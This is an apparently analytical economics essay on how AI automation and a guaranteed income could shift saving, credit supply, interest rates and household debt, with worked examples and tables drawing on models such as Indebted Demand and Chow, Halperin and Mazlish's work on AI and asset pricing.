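Unemployment insurance covers an occasional loss of income, whereas a guaranteed income is permanent, which limits what evidence from the first can show about the second. The difference also weakens some parts of the argument that a secure income leads to more debt and larger crises, and strengthens others.

#### Saving

A guaranteed income partly insures workers against losing their jobs. For a worker earning $36,000, a guaranteed $12,000 a year is slightly more than the model's most generous unemployment benefits, which would pay $10,800 over a year without work. For a worker earning $75,000, it is much less than the $22,500 those benefits would pay. Low earners might therefore reduce their emergency savings about as much as in the model, and high earners much less.

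People who live entirely on the payment have no wage to lose, but they still need savings for car repairs, medical bills and possible cuts to the payment. They may have too little money to save.

#### Lending

Lenders would probably respond more strongly to a guaranteed income than to unemployment insurance. Unemployment insurance only reduces the risk of default, while a permanent payment also counts as income on a loan application, so it can immediately raise the amount someone qualifies for. If the payment replaced a larger wage, though, the person would qualify for less than before, and total debt could fall. The argument that a secure income leads to more debt and larger crises is therefore strongest where people receive the payment on top of their wages.

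#### Downturns

Government spending on unemployment benefits rises automatically in a recession, but a flat payment stays the same. Employed borrowers would receive the payment during a bust, unlike those in Arslan and colleagues' model, but they would also have received it before the bust and might already have committed it to a larger mortgage. A government could add a temporary supplement in a bad year. This would resemble the surprise increase that helped in the model, if the government could afford it and people hadn't borrowed in expectation of it.

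If most people lived on a payment that kept its value instead of wages, layoffs couldn't cause mass default, which would remove one of the main causes of past credit crises. Lenders would still face falls in house prices and jumps in interest rates, and either could lead to a wider shortage of credit if banks had too little capital.

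## Who would lend, and at what interest rate, when profits replace wages

Much of the money that lenders lend comes from other people's savings. If AI did much of the work that people now do, some of what firms now pay in wages would go to their owners as profit. People who own a lot of capital, such as company shares and rental property, tend to save more of their income than people who live on wages. Lenders could therefore have more money to lend as wage income fell, but fewer people they would trust to repay it.

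### How much people would save

Suppose a country's national income is 100. Owners of capital receive all the profits and save 30% of their income. Everyone else lives on wages and saves 5%.

| | Owners' income | Others' income | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of 60 | 40 | 60 | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| Wages of 30 | 70 | 30 | 21 + 1.5 = 22.5 |
| Wages of 30, plus a transfer of 20 funded by a tax on owners | 50 | 50 | 15 + 2.5 = 17.5 |

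When wages fall from 60 to 30, total saving rises by half. The transfer reverses two thirds of that increase, so saving remains above its original level.

The actual gap in saving rates may be wider. *Indebted Demand* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2021) cites an estimate that the top 1% of American earners save 51 cents of each dollar of long-run income, compared with 13 cents for households in the middle.

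The example keeps national income at 100, so it doesn't show what happens when the wage share falls but workers earn more. Saving depends largely on the wage share, while borrowers' ability to repay depends on how much they earn. If AI doubled national income to 200 and the wage share fell from 60% to 40%, workers would receive 80 instead of 60. Lenders would then have more money to lend and, on average, safer borrowers.

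### Whether wages would fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into tasks of varying complexity and suppose that technology can do ever more complex ones. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in capital. They find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of human work and machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many people competing for the remaining tasks. Saving by capital owners could therefore help workers by funding the investment that keeps labour valuable.

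In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI reduces labour's share of income only if firms can easily substitute it for workers, and wages can rise even as that share falls. The US may already be experiencing this combination. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of US income fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that further automation would raise average wages. Even if the average rises, office workers whose jobs disappear could still lose income.

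New kinds of work could limit the fall. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60% if new tasks fully offset those lost to automation. Even the lower figure is well above the 30 in the example.

Lost wages might also fail to become profits. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes an adverse case in which automation lowers total wages and consumption and shrinks the capital stock by about a fifth. Firms still automate because it is profitable for them, and highly skilled workers gain. The result depends partly on an assumption that automated equipment wears out faster, so owners must spend more to replace it.

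### Where the extra saving would go

When wages fall from 60 to 30 in the example, people save an extra 7.5. Companies could borrow this money to build data centres, the government or other households could borrow it, or some of it could go abroad. If nobody wanted to borrow it, spending would fall short of what the economy could produce. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) warns that AI could cause such a slump because workers spend most of their income, though looser monetary policy could turn the slump into a boom.

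The economist Basil Halperin, like Citadel Securities, doubts that spending would collapse as it does in CitriniResearch's scenario, because the income from production must go to somebody (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). But if that income goes to people who want to save most of it, interest rates may have to fall a long way before anybody spends it.

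The savings of the rich can end up as loans to other households, as they have in the United States. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) traces savings through banks, funds and companies to the people who borrowed them. For example, a rich shareholder might own part of a company that keeps its cash in a bank, and the bank might lend that cash to homebuyers. Between 1982 and 2007, the net debts of the bottom 90% of Americans by wealth grew by an amount equal to 39% of national income. The top 1% financed about 30% of that increase. Domestic investment did not rise along with their extra saving.

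After the 2008 crisis, the government took over as the main borrower. Atif Mian (IMF, 2026) shows that private debt stayed roughly flat relative to GDP while public debt grew. Something similar could happen if AI displaced many workers. A worker without a wage has little income to borrow against, but a government can tax profits, so it could borrow on behalf of people whom lenders refuse.

### How saving by the rich can lower interest rates

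*Indebted Demand* explains how inequality can produce both low interest rates and high household debt. Its model divides people into savers, representing the top 1%, and borrowers, representing everyone else. When savers receive a larger share of income, they want to save more, and interest rates must fall until borrowers borrow the extra savings. Borrowers then pay interest to savers, who spend less of it than the borrowers would have. This holds down total spending, so rates have to fall further.

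The most that borrowers can owe, as a share of GDP, is

d = ℓ / r,

where ℓ is the yearly income from their homes and other assets that lenders accept as collateral, and r is the interest rate. This has the same form as the limit on borrowing against a guaranteed income. Mian and colleagues set ℓ at 2.48% of GDP, which gives household debt of 45% of GDP at an interest rate of 5.5%, as in the United States in 1980. At a rate of 3.5%, the same collateral supports debt of 71% of GDP.

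One estimate is that a 10% increase in the wealth of the richest households lowers interest rates by about 0.2 percentage points. It assumes that these households earn about 3 cents a year on each extra dollar, after allowing for economic growth, and spend 1 cent of that. The 1 cent is a rough average of European estimates. Using a Swedish estimate of 2.8 cents instead would reduce the effect to 0.02 points.

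#### Inequality and crises

Michael Kumhof and Romain Rancière observed in a 2010 IMF paper that before both the 1929 and 2008 crises, the rich received a growing share of American income and other households' debts rose sharply. In a later model, from Kumhof, Rancière and Winant's *Inequality, Leverage, and Crises*, high earners' growing share of income leads to more household debt and eventually to a crisis. According to Kumhof's *Income inequality causes higher debt leverage among all but the richest households* (2015), that growing share can account for about three quarters of the rise in US debt from 1983 to 2008.

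The fit is impressive, but the researchers built the model with those decades in mind, so it is a weaker test than a successful prediction would be. The two models also differ on interest rates. Rising inequality lowers them permanently in *Indebted Demand* but leaves them unchanged in the long run in Kumhof and colleagues' model.

The fall in American interest rates before 2008 suggests that households borrowed partly because the rich had more to lend. If households had borrowed only because their pay lagged behind their spending, rates should have risen. But ageing populations and savings from abroad could also have lowered rates, and deregulation made it easier to borrow.

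#### Borrowers without wages

*Indebted Demand* assumes that borrowers' debts depend only on their collateral, so people who lost their wages could still borrow as much against their homes as before. This is the weakest premise when applied to displacement, because actual mortgage lenders would turn many of them away. Most of the Americans who borrowed before 2008 had wages to make their payments with, so that period can't show whether savings would be lent to households without wages. Rates on government bonds could fall while lending to displaced workers nearly stopped.

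On the other hand, automation could strengthen the effect on rates. When capital can easily replace borrowers' labour, low interest rates encourage firms to automate. That shifts more income to owners, who save more of it, and rates fall again.

### How AI growth can raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. If enough of them save less or borrow more, interest rates rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this argument to AI using a standard formula:

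r = ρ + g / σ.

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption, ρ measures people's impatience, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which some researchers think AI could cause, gives 31%. A serious risk that AI would kill everyone would also raise rates, because people would see less point in saving.

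Chow and colleagues use prices of inflation-linked bonds and forecasts covering 89 countries to support the link between growth and interest rates. Real interest rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates also tended to precede faster growth. This is good evidence about ordinary changes in growth, but no country in the data grew at close to 30% a year for decades, so the 31% figure is a long extrapolation.

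#### Who expects to be richer

The formula treats everyone as one household whose consumption grows. An office worker who fears losing a job to AI has good reason to save more, even in a booming economy. When σ is 1, a version of the formula that allows for uncertainty subtracts half the variance of consumption growth from the interest rate. Suppose the typical saver expects consumption growth of 5%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The real interest rate is then 1.5%, compared with 6% if the growth were certain.

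PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* similarly argues that AI may lower interest rates over the medium term, even if it raises growth in the long run, because worried people will save more and want safe assets. PIMCO is a large bond investor, and falling rates raise the value of the bonds it already holds.

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) makes another objection, that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept one version of this, that people who expected to be rich might still want to save for valuable new products if AI made them possible, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life.

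Competition for wealth could push interest rates up even if people wanted to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that the income from automated labour will go to households in proportion to their wealth. People then accept a lower return on capital because owning it gives them a claim on that future income. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up that claim, and so wants a higher interest rate. In the model, one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The result depends heavily on the assumed rule for dividing the income, which taxes or public ownership could change.

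### Interest rates so far

AI investment already seems to be putting some upward pressure on interest rates. The five largest investors in data centres spent about $200 billion in 2024 and should spend almost $1 trillion in 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). That would be nearly a fifth of all US private investment at its current level. Yet total private investment has stayed at about the same share of GDP since 2018, partly because housing investment has shrunk. High interest rates have discouraged homebuilding, and data centres also compete with homebuilders for money and building materials.

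By October 2026, central bankers meeting in Bangkok were warning that AI investment was raising borrowing costs around the world, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026). The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank had raised rates in September. AI was only one of several causes, because governments were also borrowing heavily for defence and energy, and wars had pushed up energy prices.

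Long-term rates are still far below what the growth formula implies for explosive growth. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but within its historical range. With the same values of ρ and σ, that corresponds to consumption growth of 1.75% a year. Halperin infers that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. Investors could be wrong, though, and fear of displacement by AI could be making people save more, which would keep rates down.

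The forces pushing interest rates up and down might also dominate at different times. In *Indebted Demand*, a shift of income towards the rich can set off an investment boom that temporarily slows the fall in interest rates. Once the boom fades, rates fall faster. If AI followed this pattern, credit might be expensive for households while companies were building data centres and become cheap later, when many people no longer had the wages to qualify for it.

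### What cheaper money would do for household A

The next table shows how a change of two percentage points in the interest rate would affect a new 30-year mortgage for household A, the couple who borrowed $400,000 at 6.5% and pay $1,300 a month for property tax, insurance and other debts. The income column assumes that the lender accepts a debt-to-income ratio of 50%.

| Mortgage rate | Monthly payment on $400,000 | Yearly income needed | Loan that $2,528 a month would repay |
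|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $2,027 | $80,000 | $499,000 |
| 6.5% | $2,528 | $92,000 | $400,000 |
| 8.5% | $3,076 | $105,000 | $329,000 |

If the couple still earned $150,000, they would qualify at any of these rates. Their existing mortgage has a fixed rate, so higher rates wouldn't affect it. If rates fell, they could refinance and save about $500 a month.

On 40% of their old pay, or $60,000 a year, they wouldn't qualify for the loan even at 4.5%. The rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. With no wages and a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month each, they wouldn't qualify at any interest rate, because their other bills alone would exceed half their income.

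Interest rates would also affect what the couple could get for their home. A buyer who could afford $2,528 a month could borrow $71,000 less at 8.5% than at 6.5%. High rates and falling wages together would be especially dangerous for lenders, because more owners would need to sell when buyers could pay less.

#### Default risk and the cost of funds

For unsecured loans, a rise in default risk can easily outweigh a fall in the lender's cost of funds. The one-year loan with a 2% default risk has a break-even rate of 6.7%. If funds became two percentage points cheaper, that rate would fall to about 4.7%, but it would return to 6.7% if the default risk rose to 4.3%.

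At a default risk of 20%, the same fall in funding costs lowers the break-even rate from 25% to 22.6%. Even a lender that paid nothing for its funds would have to charge 19% to break even. Plentiful savings would therefore mainly benefit borrowers who still had good wages or collateral.

### Borrowing, transfers and shared ownership

Loans could replace lost wages for a while. In the example where wages fall to 30, suppose owners lend all of the 21 they save each year to everyone else. The borrowers can spend 51 in the first year, not far below the 57 they spent when wages were 60. But at 5% interest, they owe 210 after ten years and pay 10.5 a year in interest, which leaves them 40.5 to spend. After 20 years, their yearly interest equals the 21 they borrow. The loans would leave none of the owners' saving for investment, and real lenders would probably stop long before then.

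A tax-funded transfer of 20 would let the same people spend 47.5 every year without debt. The tax would take about 29% of owners' income. Total saving would be 17.5, so there would still be more money for investment than when wages were 60, provided the tax didn't make owners save less or move their capital abroad. If the government borrowed the 20 instead of taxing owners, private saving would be 23.5, but only 3.5 would remain for everything else.

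*Indebted Demand* also favours redistribution over more borrowing. In its model, cancelling debts raises output temporarily, but people go back into debt unless inequality or lending limits also change. When interest rates can't fall any further, redistribution leaves the rich no worse off, because other people's extra spending raises output enough to restore the income the rich lost. That result depends on a shortage of spending, so it would not apply in an AI investment boom in which central banks were raising rates.

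#### Owning capital instead

People could also receive profits directly by owning some of the capital. If the people outside the owning group held shares that paid them 20 in total, their income would be the same as with the transfer. Unlike a transfer, the shares could gain value as AI replaced their work and raised profits. However, dividends would be less steady than the transfer, and badly chosen shares could become worthless even while other companies profited from AI.

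Few workers could build up enough capital from their wages. If Household B, the renter who earns $36,000, saved 5% of income and earned a 4% return after inflation, it would need about 52 years to accumulate the $300,000 that yields $12,000 a year. If AI raised returns to 10%, B would need only $120,000 and could save it in about 21 years, though B's wages might not last that long.

A government could give people shares or hold them in a public fund, but it would have to buy the capital or take it from its owners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that advanced AI will make capital a close substitute for labour, and that the rich will pull further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) reports that they see a global progressive tax on capital as almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality, but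 questions who would actually pay it. If the tax led owners to invest less, some of the cost could fall on workers, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages depend on investment keeping up with automation.

Shares would also give people something to borrow against. A lender that accepted them as security for up to half their value could lend $150,000 against a $300,000 holding. A guaranteed income that the law protected from creditors would offer no security. But borrowers who pledged their shares and then defaulted would lose both the shares and the income from them. A law against selling or pledging the shares would prevent this, but the shares would then support no more borrowing than a protected guaranteed income.
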